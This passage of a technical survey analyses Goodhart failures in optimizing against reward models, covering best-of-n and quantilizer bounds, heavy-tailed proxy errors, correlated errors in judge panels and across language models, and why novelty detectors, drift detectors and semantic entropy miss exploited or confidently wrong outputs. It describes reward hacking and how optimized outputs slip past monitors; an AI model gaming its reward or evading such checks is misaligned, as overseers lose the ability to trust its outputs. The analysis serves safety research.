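expected harm under π = Σ π(y)h(y) ≤ C · Σ π_ref(y)h(y) = C × reference harm

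For best-of-n sampling, C = n. This follows from a formula that *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves for the case where no two outputs have the same score. If a is the probability that an ordinary output scores no higher than y, and b is the probability that it scores strictly lower, the system selects y with probability aⁿ − bⁿ. The reference probability of y is a − b, and aⁿ − bⁿ is at most n times that.

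The same bound applies to a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of ordinary outputs instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that maximize a utility function that omits something important (her paper was announced in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the proof that a quantilizer picks any action at most 1/q times as often as the reference distribution does, so C = 1/q. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer makes any ordinary error at most ten times as frequent.

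In the example with the 1% flaw, suppose each flawed answer does one unit of harm. The reference harm is 0.01 per answer, so the bound for the best of 100 is 1, but the actual harm is 0.63. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks only from the flawed 1% and reaches its bound of 1. With q = 0.1, one pick in ten is flawed and the harm is 0.1. The guarantee is therefore weak for common flaws under strong selection, but more useful for rare disasters under mild selection. For example, if an ordinary output causes a disaster once in 10 million draws, the best of 10 causes one at most once in a million selections.

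Selecting from more candidates also brings diminishing gains in true reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that when true rewards are normally distributed, even a selector with perfect knowledge of them gains on average less than √(2 log N) standard deviations from N candidates. The exact averages are 1.54 for 10 candidates and 2.51 for 100. Going from 10 to 100 raises the best possible average gain by about 60%, while the chance of returning the 1% flaw rises more than sixfold. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect proxy hard enough must lower the true reward.

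The guarantee has practical limits too. *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would estimate the reference harm or choose an acceptable level of risk. If one in a million ordinary outputs does serious damage, a sample of ten thousand will probably contain none of them. The ratio also compounds over successive choices, so a system that takes the better of two options at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of steps up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as it would be without that selection.

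The condition that harm is never negative also matters. Suppose the proxy leaves out an effect worth +100 for half of ordinary actions and −100 for the other half. The average is zero, so ordinary behaviour seems harmless, but an optimizer might choose only from the bad half. Carey shows that a version of the guarantee survives if the omitted effect has a known upper limit. If it has only a known lower limit, a quantilizer's guarantee is worse than that of imitating ordinary behaviour or of fully optimizing the proxy. If it has no limit in either direction, imitation is the only strategy with a guarantee.

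### Heavy-tailed errors and small divergences

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, rather than limiting the density ratio directly. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the new model's outputs. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the original will keep producing outputs that the reward model scores accurately. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

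The proxy is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The optimizer raises the total probability of outputs whose error is above some very high level t to c/t, for a constant c. Since each of these outputs has an error of at least t, the average error rises by about c or more. As t grows, the change in probability shrinks towards zero, and so does the KL divergence.

A model can exploit errors in the reward while changing very little. Suppose an error exceeds t with probability t⁻³, so an ordinary model makes an error above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. If a new model makes such errors once in a thousand outputs, its average error is at least 1 higher, and its KL divergence from the ordinary model is about 0.013. If it instead makes errors above 1 million once in 10,000 outputs, the average error rises by at least 100 and the divergence is only 0.003. Larger but rarer errors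 can therefore increase the reward without limit while the true value stays the same.

This is consistent with the density-ratio bound. In the case with errors above 1 million, the ratio for the exploited outputs is 10¹⁴, but the average log ratio over all outputs stays small because the exploited ones are still rare. A limit of 100 on the ratio would have ruled out this policy.

The theorem also doesn't show that the exploited outputs look familiar. An output that the original model would produce once in 10¹⁸ draws may well be bizarre, and an alarm on single outputs might catch it. A batch test would be less likely to, since only one output in 10,000 has changed. The theorem is a reason not to treat a small divergence as evidence that each output is safe, because the divergence describes the policy as a whole.

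With light-tailed errors, a small divergence limits how far the average error can rise. If the errors are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. The tail matters in the same way when an optimizer accepts outputs whose proxy score is above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the true value of the accepted outputs grows without limit if the errors are sufficiently light-tailed. If they are heavy-tailed, it falls back to the ordinary average, because a very high score is then almost always due to a very large error.

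El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same threshold rule and found that stricter selection can do harm. When the true value is bounded and the errors follow a power law, the proxy and the true value become negatively correlated among the top scorers. As a rough guide for this case, they calculate that a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.9 is safe only for selecting the top 49% or more of candidates. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. All the candidates come from the original population, so the failure requires no new kinds of input. With normally distributed errors, the correlation among top scorers falls to zero, but extremely slowly.

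Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Rewards for 16,000 answers from a language model were roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for inputs with extremely high rewards, but the highest-scoring one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. On this evidence, the catastrophic case didn't apply to those models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

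Light tails are no guarantee in practice, because errors probably depend on true value. Controlled tests have shown that reward models with light-tailed scores still fail under optimization, and Kwa and colleagues suggest this dependence as the reason. In one of their examples, true value is normally distributed with variance 1. The proxy is exact for outputs more than one unit from the average, and has an error with variance 4 for those in between. It is unbiased at every level of true value. Yet only outputs in the middle band can get a large boost, so the highest scores come almost entirely from there, and the average true value of the selected outputs can't rise much above 1 however strict the selection. The optimizer therefore picks common, mediocre outputs with large errors over the best ones.

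### Whether Bayesian uncertainty is enough

One response is to make the optimizer allow for errors in its proxy. In the regressional example, an agent given the variances would halve every score, and so estimate a true value of 1.5 for a candidate that scores 3. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment, has argued for a general version of this idea, in which the agent keeps a probability distribution over possible utility functions and maximizes the expected value. Armstrong claims that no Goodhart problem remains if the agent properly accounts for all the uncertainty.

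In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski disagrees, arguing that a weighted average of candidate utility functions that are each somewhat wrong is also somewhat wrong. The average might withstand more optimization before it breaks down, but he sees no reason to think it would never break down.

Armstrong's claim would follow if the probabilities were objectively correct. A weaker assumption is realizability, meaning that at least one hypothesis in the agent's set is true. Without it, the agent can keep erring in the same direction however much evidence it sees, like the bank that considered only default rates of 5% and 20% when the true rate was 10%. Demski thinks calibration is a better target for regressional failures. An agent is calibrated if nobody could improve its estimates by systematically raising or lowering them according to their size. An agent can become calibrated without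 a true hypothesis, but it needs feedback on how its past estimates turned out. Calibration also offers little protection at extreme values that the agent has rarely seen.

Including the true hypothesis in the set may not be enough, because the optimizer can choose an option that is bad under that hypothesis but good under the others. Suppose the bank gives a probability of 40% to the correct way of valuing a loan and 30% to each of two wrong ones. A loan worth −5 on the correct valuation and +10 on each wrong one has an expected value of 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × 10 = 4. The bank prefers it to a loan worth 3 on all three valuations, even though the correct valuation is the most probable. Demski says that, as a first approximation, the true function needs a weight above one half to be guaranteed any consideration.

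In the comments, Armstrong accepted that realizability is necessary but said his approach satisfies it. He defines human preferences as the output of a specified process, so the correct answer is in the set by definition, provided the set is large enough. He also said the one-half threshold applies only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If losing something important sharply lowers the true utility, it will also sharply lower the weighted average, and the optimizer will avoid it. In the loan example, a value of −50 on the correct valuation would bring the expected value down to −14.

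Demski agreed that such information can reduce the problem but wasn't sure it can eliminate it. He preferred methods that don't assume a true hypothesis, partly because people may not have an exact utility function. He also saw some reason for optimism, since plausible hypotheses generalize from the same data and should therefore agree on a good deal.

That agreement helps only if the data are right. If the bank's labels record only first-year repayment, every hypothesis that fits them will overrate loans that fail later, so uncertainty over the hypotheses gives the agent no reason to be cautious.

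### Why agreement between judges can't reveal a shared error

Shared errors cause the same problem when engineers use a panel of judges, each of which is a reward model or a language model instructed to grade answers. If the judges make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels some of the errors, and disagreement warns of the rest. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, preprint, August 2026) calculates what happens when the judges make the same mistakes.

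Suppose judge j gives an answer the score

q + c + uⱼ

where q is the answer's true quality, c is the error that all the judges share on that answer, and uⱼ is the judge's own error. All the errors average zero over ordinary answers and are independent of one another. For a panel of J judges,

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. The shared error c raises every score and their mean by the same amount, so it cancels when the mean is subtracted and doesn't affect disagreement, however large it is.

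With J = 5, Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.05, the mean score's error has a variance of 1.01, but the expected disagreement is only 0.04. If the judges had no shared error and Var(u) = 5.05, the mean score would be equally unreliable, with an error variance of 1.01, but the expected disagreement would be 4.04, about a hundred times as large.

Adding judges would help only the panel without a shared error. With 100 judges, the error variance would fall to about 0.05 for that panel but stay just above 1 for the panel with the shared error. Afrin and Shihab express this as an effective number of judges, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors. In the panel with the shared error, ρ is about 0.95, so the five judges are equivalent to 1.04 independent ones.

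Selecting answers by their scores then exploits the shared error. Suppose an optimizer generates 100 answers of equal quality and picks the one with the highest mean score from that panel. If the errors are normal, the panel will overrate the winner by about 2.5 on average. The winner's expected disagreement is still 0.04, because for independent normal errors the judges' spread around their mean is unrelated to the mean. If disagreement is the novelty score, the winner therefore looks familiar even though it is overrated. For a wider class of light-tailed errors, Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overrating is at most √(2v log K) for K candidates, where v is a measure of the variance of the mean score's error. Any error that all the judges make on every answer to the question adds to the overrating but doesn't affect which answer wins.

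Afrin and Shihab conclude that no analysis of the judges' scores can identify the shared error without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. If we add to the true quality any function of the answers that averages zero, and subtract the same function from the shared error, every judge's score stays the same. The scores therefore fit two different accounts of which answers are good equally well. The argument resembles the proof for input-only alarms, in which two labelling rules fit the same inputs. It takes only a line of algebra, so readers can check it without relying on the preprint's experiments.

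The outside measure can also be wrong. If engineers use a stronger model's grades as a stand-in for true quality, any mistake in those grades makes all the judges appear wrong in the same direction, just as a shared error would. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The covariance between errors measured against one and errors measured against the other then reflects only the judges' own mistakes. They recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, because two closely related language models could share an error.

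## Controlled tests of novelty detectors when labels or classes change

Researchers who create a shift themselves know which inputs a detector should flag. With images, they usually train a classifier on some classes and test the detector on others. A few experiments instead change the labels and keep the inputs the same, which is the case the total-variation proof covers. With language models, researchers ask questions with known answers and check whether the wrong answers come with any sign of uncertainty.

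### New classes of image

Li and colleagues first measured the best performance a detector could achieve using a trained classifier's features. They took four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and three sets of unfamiliar images: ImageNet-OOD (objects from other classes), Textures (surfaces and patterns) and iNaturalist (plants and animals). For each network they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector has no unfamiliar examples to learn from, because nobody knows in advance what they will look like. Yet on the harder sets even the oracle could not cleanly separate familiar from unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-OOD its AUROC stayed below 0.95 with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger network trained on internet-scale data.

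A more flexible classifier than a linear one might get more out of the same features, so Li and colleagues go slightly too far in calling the remaining error irreducible. Real detectors also fall well short of the linear oracle, partly because they have no way to identify which features matter. When the researchers kept only the directions in feature space that, in hindsight, best distinguished a given unfamiliar set, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

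Even a well-trained network can lack the features needed to detect a new class. The network with an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting dogs classified its own three classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) with 95% accuracy. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks.

Detectors based on confidence missed most of the unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of ImageNet photographs and tested 14 networks on the three unfamiliar sets. The average miss rate for the maximum softmax probability was 66.5%, and three similar scores averaged more than 60%. A score with no information would miss 95%, so confidence helps somewhat. Bigger networks missed fewer images. On ImageNet-OOD, ResNet-18, a small network, missed 83%, while ViT-G/14 DINOv2 missed 56%.

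The same scores did even worse on text. With a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they had a miss rate of about 95% on SNLI, a collection of sentences from image captions. That is no better than chance. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have been confident because it was right, in which case the missed alarms did no harm.

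In one experiment, a Bayesian classifier learnt to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from increasing amounts of data. As the training set grew, its posterior narrowed and its epistemic uncertainty became less useful for detecting unfamiliar images, with performance declining towards that of an ordinary classifier. Enough photographs will show a classifier where the boundary between dogs and trucks lies, but they don't make it less likely to encounter images of other things.

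These experiments test detectors on new classes, not on changed labels. With good enough features, an oracle could learn to find a dog among cats, but its AUROC under pure concept shift would still be 0.5.

Li and colleagues advise deciding first whether the aim is to detect a shift or to cope with it. A hospital that receives scans from a new machine would probably prefer a model that still reads them correctly to one that raises an alarm. The two aims can conflict. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a sample of unrelated images, improved detection on most benchmarks but cut accuracy by over 10% on altered images of familiar classes. They find that pretraining on many classes generally helps detection. They recommend an extra "anything else" class only when engineers can collect examples representative of later inputs, and they advise caution with Bayesian methods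 and ensembles when training data are plentiful. In the long run, they want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

### The same photographs with different labels

Sanderink's preprint contains the cleanest comparison between a shift that changes the inputs and one that doesn't. The classifier was a network with 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the novelty score came from a second model trained to predict the classifier's loss on each image. Loss is higher when the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. Sanderink averaged the predicted losses over each batch of images to get one score per batch.

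The visible shift came from CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths to the same 10,000 test images, giving 95 batches. Sanderink counted a batch as broken if the classifier's actual loss was more than double its loss on clean images, and 78 of the 95 were. The average predicted loss separated the broken batches from the rest with an AUROC of 0.955. A simple density score did about as well, at 0.961.

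For the invisible shift, Sanderink kept the 10,000 clean images and rearranged their labels at random in 95 ways. The classifier's average loss ranged from 0.46, the same as with the original labels, to 16.26. The average predicted loss did not change, so its AUROC was 0.500. Seven other methods, including Average Thresholded Confidence and disagreement between two networks, had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on the corrupted images and 0.500 on the relabelled ones. A check that used the correct labels scored 1.000 on both sets.

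Sanderink describes the 0.500 as mechanically guaranteed, because none of the methods that failed receives the labels. The comparison is still a useful warning about benchmarks. Engineers who tested their monitor only on corrupted images would get excellent results and have good reason to trust it, even though the loss could rise 35-fold without changing the monitor's reading.

The preprint calls some of the corruptions in the visible test "concept shift" because they can change what the picture shows. The average predicted loss tracked the actual loss as closely on these batches as on the others, because these corruptions also changed the pixels.

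### A backtest on stock rankings

Sanderink also tried the method on a less artificial problem. A model ranked up to 100 AI-linked American companies by their expected returns over the next 20 trading days. The ranking's quality on any date is the rank correlation between predicted and actual returns, so a negative value means that higher-ranked companies tended to have lower returns. A second model predicted how far each company's rank would be from its actual rank, and Sanderink averaged these predictions across companies to get a daily warning score.

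Over 1,865 trading days, the warning score identified bad days with an AUROC of about 0.55. Sanderink then built a monitor that compares the ranking with the returns so far after five of the 20 days and accumulates evidence that the ranking is failing. Its AUROC for identifying sustained breakdowns was 0.796, compared with 0.714 for a monitor that waits the full 20 days.

The gap between 0.55 and 0.796 overstates the advantage of monitoring outcomes, because the two figures refer to different targets. The sustained breakdowns are defined by realised returns, so the early-outcome monitor overlaps somewhat with its target. Sanderink reports a fairer comparison using a health index based mainly on past outcomes. When the target was whether the ranking would do badly that same day, the index had an AUROC of 0.52 and the warning score 0.55, so neither was much use. When the target was whether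 recently completed 20-day forecasts had been good, the index reached 0.72 and the warning score 0.53. Most of the index's success comes from persistence, since a model that has been ranking badly tends to keep doing so for a while.

In the last 84 days of the data, the warning score alone reached 0.750. The input distribution was also shifting then, so this does not contradict the theorem. It shows that a real market change can be partly visible in the inputs.

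Sanderink acknowledges several weaknesses in the backtest. He chose the companies already knowing which ones had benefited from AI. In the final 14-month test period, the ranking model's median correlation was 0.017, below the minimum of 0.04 set in advance. Sanderink designed the monitoring method after seeing the kind of failure that this period contains, and no live trading results support it. A policy that stopped trading when the health index was low had a worse Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) than trading throughout, at 1.88 against 2.73. The backtest agrees with the theory, but a different choice of companies or target could have produced different results.

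### Swapped labels in data streams

Research on data streams offers a broader test because it compares detectors that read only inputs with detectors that also use labels. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, ran 14 detectors on seven real streams, including electricity prices and types of forest cover. They shuffled each stream to remove any existing drift and then introduced one change at a random point, with 50 trials for each stream and type of change. A classifier predicted each example and then learnt from its correct label.

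The four kinds of change were:

- permuted features, where the columns of the input switch places
- a filtered feature, where examples with a high value of one feature disappear
- a thinned class, where many examples of one class disappear
- swapped labels, where every example of one class gets the label of another and the inputs stay the same.

The measure of success was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of changes the detector catches). The table gives average F1 scores for sudden changes.

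| Detector | What it monitors | Permuted features | Filtered feature | Thinned class | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD(X) | The inputs | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| STUDD | How well a second model imitates the classifier | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| SEED | The classifier's errors | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | The classifier's errors | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

ABCD(X) was the best of the 14 detectors on permuted features and useless on swapped labels, as the theory predicts. But it also failed on the filtered feature, even though removing every example above a feature's median changes P(x). The total-variation bound only sets an upper limit on performance, and an actual detector can do much worse. So a low score for an input-only detector does not prove that the change was undetectable from the inputs.

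STUDD does not use labels directly, yet it detected 41% of the sudden label swaps, possibly because the classifier kept learning from new labels, which changed its predictions and made the classifier harder to imitate. The proof covers only models that stay fixed. Many of STUDD's detections may also have been due to chance, because it raised many false alarms. When the swap was gradual, only 6% of its alarms were correct.

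Access to labels made detection possible but not easy. SEED had the highest F1 score on swapped labels, at only 0.37, and caught 58% of the sudden swaps. Cerqueira and colleagues found that GMA, another detector that monitors errors, caught every swap, but at most 8% of its alarms were correct. One difficulty is that a swap affects only one class. If a stream has ten equally common classes, relabelling one raises the error rate by at most ten percentage points, and the rise fades as the classifier learns the new rule. Detection also depended on the classifier. On the electricity stream, SEED's F1 score for swapped labels was 0.54 with the classifier used in the main tests and 0.82 with a boosted ensemble.

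In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) examined ten methods that need no labels, since labelling every example is often too expensive. They tested seven on 11 real streams and left out three that were too slow or depended on chance. Real streams make the test more realistic, but the results are harder to interpret because usually nobody knows whether or when the labelling rule changed. Researchers often check instead whether retraining after each alarm improves accuracy but, as Cerqueira and colleagues point out, this mixes up the quality of the detector with the classifier's ability to adapt. If a label-free detector does well on such a stream, it is probably because the inputs changed too.

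### Consistent wrong answers from language models

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it draws its words at random from a probability distribution. Semantic entropy turns this variation into an uncertainty score. The system asks the question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, two answers belong to the same group if a second model judges that each implies the other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then

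semantic entropy = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Suppose the system asks for the capital of Australia five times. Three answers of Canberra and two of Sydney give a semantic entropy of 0.67. Five identical answers give zero, whether the answer is Canberra or Sydney.

Farquhar and colleagues made semantic entropy well known in 2024. According to *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), they explicitly distinguished confidently wrong answers from the unstable ones the method is meant to catch. Later work does not always keep this distinction. *HalluScan*, for example, treats low semantic entropy as a sign that an answer is factually grounded.

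That inference can fail badly. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers a model repeated consistently were wrong. On those datasets, an answer with zero semantic entropy is only slightly more likely to be true than false.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. With five answers to each question, the average entropy was 0.115 for incorrect answers and 0.060 for correct ones. This difference was too small to be of much use, and the AUROC was only 0.58. Probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activations, scored between 0.77 and 0.92 on the same task, so the model contained some information about correctness even though its answers varied little. TruthfulQA is a hard case for semantic entropy by design, because a model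 trained on human writing can learn the misconceptions too.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) looked only at questions for which the model had the correct knowledge. A significant share of the false answers still came with high certainty, whether measured by answer probability or semantic entropy. Confident errors therefore don't all come from falsehoods in the training data, and filling gaps in a model's knowledge would not remove them all.

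The test's settings affect how many wrong answers look consistent. *HACK* (2025) found more high-certainty false answers at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, as expected, since a lower temperature makes the choice of words less random and the likeliest answer more frequent. The number of repetitions also matters. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, five answers will all match it with probability 0.9⁵ = 59%, but 20 answers will all match it only 12% of the time. Asking more often would catch many of these errors, but it would hardly help if the model gave the wrong answer 99.9% of the time.

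Semantic entropy also misses changed facts. After an election, a model that hasn't been retrained and can't access the news will keep naming the old prime minister as consistently as before.

### When several models make the same mistake

Comparing answers from different models, rather than asking one model repeatedly, can still miss errors because models from different companies often share them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Two models from Meta's Llama family, one of which was built on a relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer in 97% of those cases. The highest figure quoted, 99.9%, was for a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. Both models were wrong on about 22% of all the questions, and an alarm based on their disagreement would have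 missed almost all of those errors.

More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. This may be because the mistakes good models still make are more likely to come from misleading questions or from errors in widely used sources. Replacing weak judges with strong ones can therefore improve their average accuracy while making their agreement less informative about the remaining errors.

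Majority voting can help less when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison slightly favors the single model, since users don't know beforehand which model will be best, and a vote that gave more weight to the stronger models might have done better.

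At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all of them were wrong on only 1.6%. The majority vote was wrong on 15.7%. So in about nine out of ten cases where the vote was wrong, at least one model was right. An alarm triggered by any disagreement would have caught those cases, but it would also have gone off whenever a weak model disagreed with a correct majority, which could easily be most of the time.

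Language models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of two models. Removing questions whose answers may have leaked into the training data raised the average to 0.78. By Afrin and Shihab's formula, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.2, three people would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

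The comparison with people is rough, because the human figures come from earlier research on different questions. Some of the correlation may also come from events that nobody could have foreseen. If three sensible forecasters each give an event a 10% chance and it happens, all three have a large error in the same direction without necessarily having made a mistake.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, since one tempting wrong option can make any two models agree. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by calculating how much agreement to expect. Among the cases where at least one of two models is wrong, it measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. The expected share depends on how often each model is wrong and how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide.

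Suppose, using invented figures, that one model is wrong on 20% of the questions and another on 30%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 6% of the questions and at least one on 44%, so both would be wrong on about 14% of the questions that either missed. If two wrong answers from other models coincide half the time, we would expect this pair to give the same wrong answer on about 7% of those questions. A pair that reached 20% would then have more in common than the difficulty of the questions and one tempting option can explain. The 87% from the Colombian test includes the effect of tempting options, so it doesn't measure how closely the models resemble each other. But for a user who relies on agreement, a shared error is the same problem whatever its cause.

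### How closely constructed shifts resemble real ones

The most useful controlled tests are those whose results aren't known in advance. Relabelling tests on fixed, input-only detectors are guaranteed to give the same result, so they can't measure how serious the problem is in practice. Other tests have produced findings that nobody could have deduced from the proof: confidence scores miss two-thirds of new-class images, monitors with full access to labels catch only some label swaps, and nearly half of a model's consistent answers can be wrong.

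Artificial shifts are also simpler than real ones. Random relabelling leaves the images unchanged, but a real change often affects the inputs too, so a detector might score slightly above an AUROC of 0.500 on real shifts. In other ways, the tests are too easy. Cerqueira and colleagues gave their detectors each correct label immediately, while a bank may wait years to learn whether a loan will be repaid. Shuffling the streams removed seasons and trends that can cause false alarms in practice, but it also removed patterns over time that might have helped a detector.

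Sanderink tried to sort real breakdowns by whether the inputs had given any warning. Of 39 breakdowns in the stock rankings, 23 (59%) had no raised drift reading in the 20 trading days beforehand. This is weak evidence that most real failures are invisible in the inputs, because "raised" here means above the average for the development period. If the readings are roughly symmetric around that average, about half of randomly chosen periods would also count as showing no warning. Sanderink also notes that the sorting is partly circular, because it uses the same drift measure that the breakdowns are then used to test.

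The results of the language model tests depend heavily on the choice of questions, and also on which models are tested. TruthfulQA concentrates on misconceptions, so semantic entropy would probably do better on everyday questions. Multiple-choice exams offer fewer ways to be wrong than open questions, which makes models more likely to share an error. The finding that more accurate models share more errors dates from mid-2025. If that pattern has continued, agreement between today's stronger models is weaker evidence that they are right than the older figures suggest.

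## Controlled tests in which an optimizer exploits a flawed proxy

In a relabelling test, the researcher decides which inputs get wrong answers, whereas an optimizer finds the proxy's errors itself. A language model trained to maximize a reward model's score drifts towards outputs that the reward model overrates, which may or may not resemble its earlier outputs. In the best-of-100 example, nearly all the flawed answers passed the detector, but only because the example assumed that the flaw had no effect on the novelty score.

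The quantity of interest is the miss rate for the optimized model's outputs that score high on the proxy and low on true value. If τ is the usual 95% threshold, set on the reference distribution, then

miss rate = P(novelty score ≤ τ | high proxy score, low true value)

Suppose an optimized model writes 1,000 answers, and 200 of them are exploits of this kind. If 150 of those 200 pass the threshold, the miss rate is 75%.

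No study found so far reports this share. Researchers have measured how far optimization shifts the whole distribution of outputs, how often certain features appear in that distribution, and where exploited outputs lie in a reward model's feature space. These results limit the possible values of the share but don't determine it.

### A proxy judged by a gold model

Measuring true value with human ratings is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized the language model's answers against a proxy and checked the results with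 the gold model.

They tried best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model towards outputs with higher reward. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold scores fit these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

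The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If α is five times β, for example, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Returning to the starting level would require choosing from about 200 billion, so in practice a best-of-n system would lose only part of its gain.

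Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in true value, because selecting on such a proxy still raises the true value. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or another Goodhart mechanism is involved. But the fall alone is not evidence that the exploited outputs looked unusual, because a reward model can make systematic errors on ordinary outputs as well as strange ones.

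KL divergence is also poor evidence. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n sampling to achieve similar results, although the two methods' plots of gold score against proxy score looked much more alike. Penalizing KL divergence didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare optimizers, because some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a very small, well-targeted change can alter the model's behaviour substantially.

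In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence gives little information about single outputs. With n = 100, it is log 100 − 99/100 = 3.6, whatever the proxy rewards. Suppose a detector flags the most novel 5% of ordinary answers. If the proxy scores those answers highest, a selected answer passes only when none of the 100 candidates is among them, which has probability 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6%. If the proxy scores them lowest, almost every selected answer passes. The pass rate can therefore be anywhere from 0.6% to almost 100% at the same divergence. The range is narrow only when selection is weak. With n = 2, the pass rate must be between 90.25% and 99.75%.

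### Later experiments with gold models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design at a larger scale to test how the useful amount of optimization depends on the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold score grew roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. This law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

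They also prove an upper bound in a simplified model:

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward, and p is the probability that a given response is a candidate answer to the prompt. With M = 300,000 and p = 0.01 (an invented value), log(1 + 2pM) is 8.7. The bound stops rising once the divergence reaches 8.7, and optimizing further risks exploiting the proxy. Ten times as much data would raise this limit only to 11.0 and increase the largest possible gain from 4.2 to 4.7 standard deviations.

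The theorem helps predict when exploitation will start, but not what it will look like. In the simplified model, the true rewards of different responses are independent, so a response is no more likely to be good because it looks familiar or resembles a good one.

The rise and fall also occurs with newer models. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a language model against an ordinary reward model built on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. The proxy score trended upwards, while the gold score rose early and then collapsed. Their gold model was trained on the same human preference data as the proxy, so the two may share errors, in which case the gold score would understate the exploitation.

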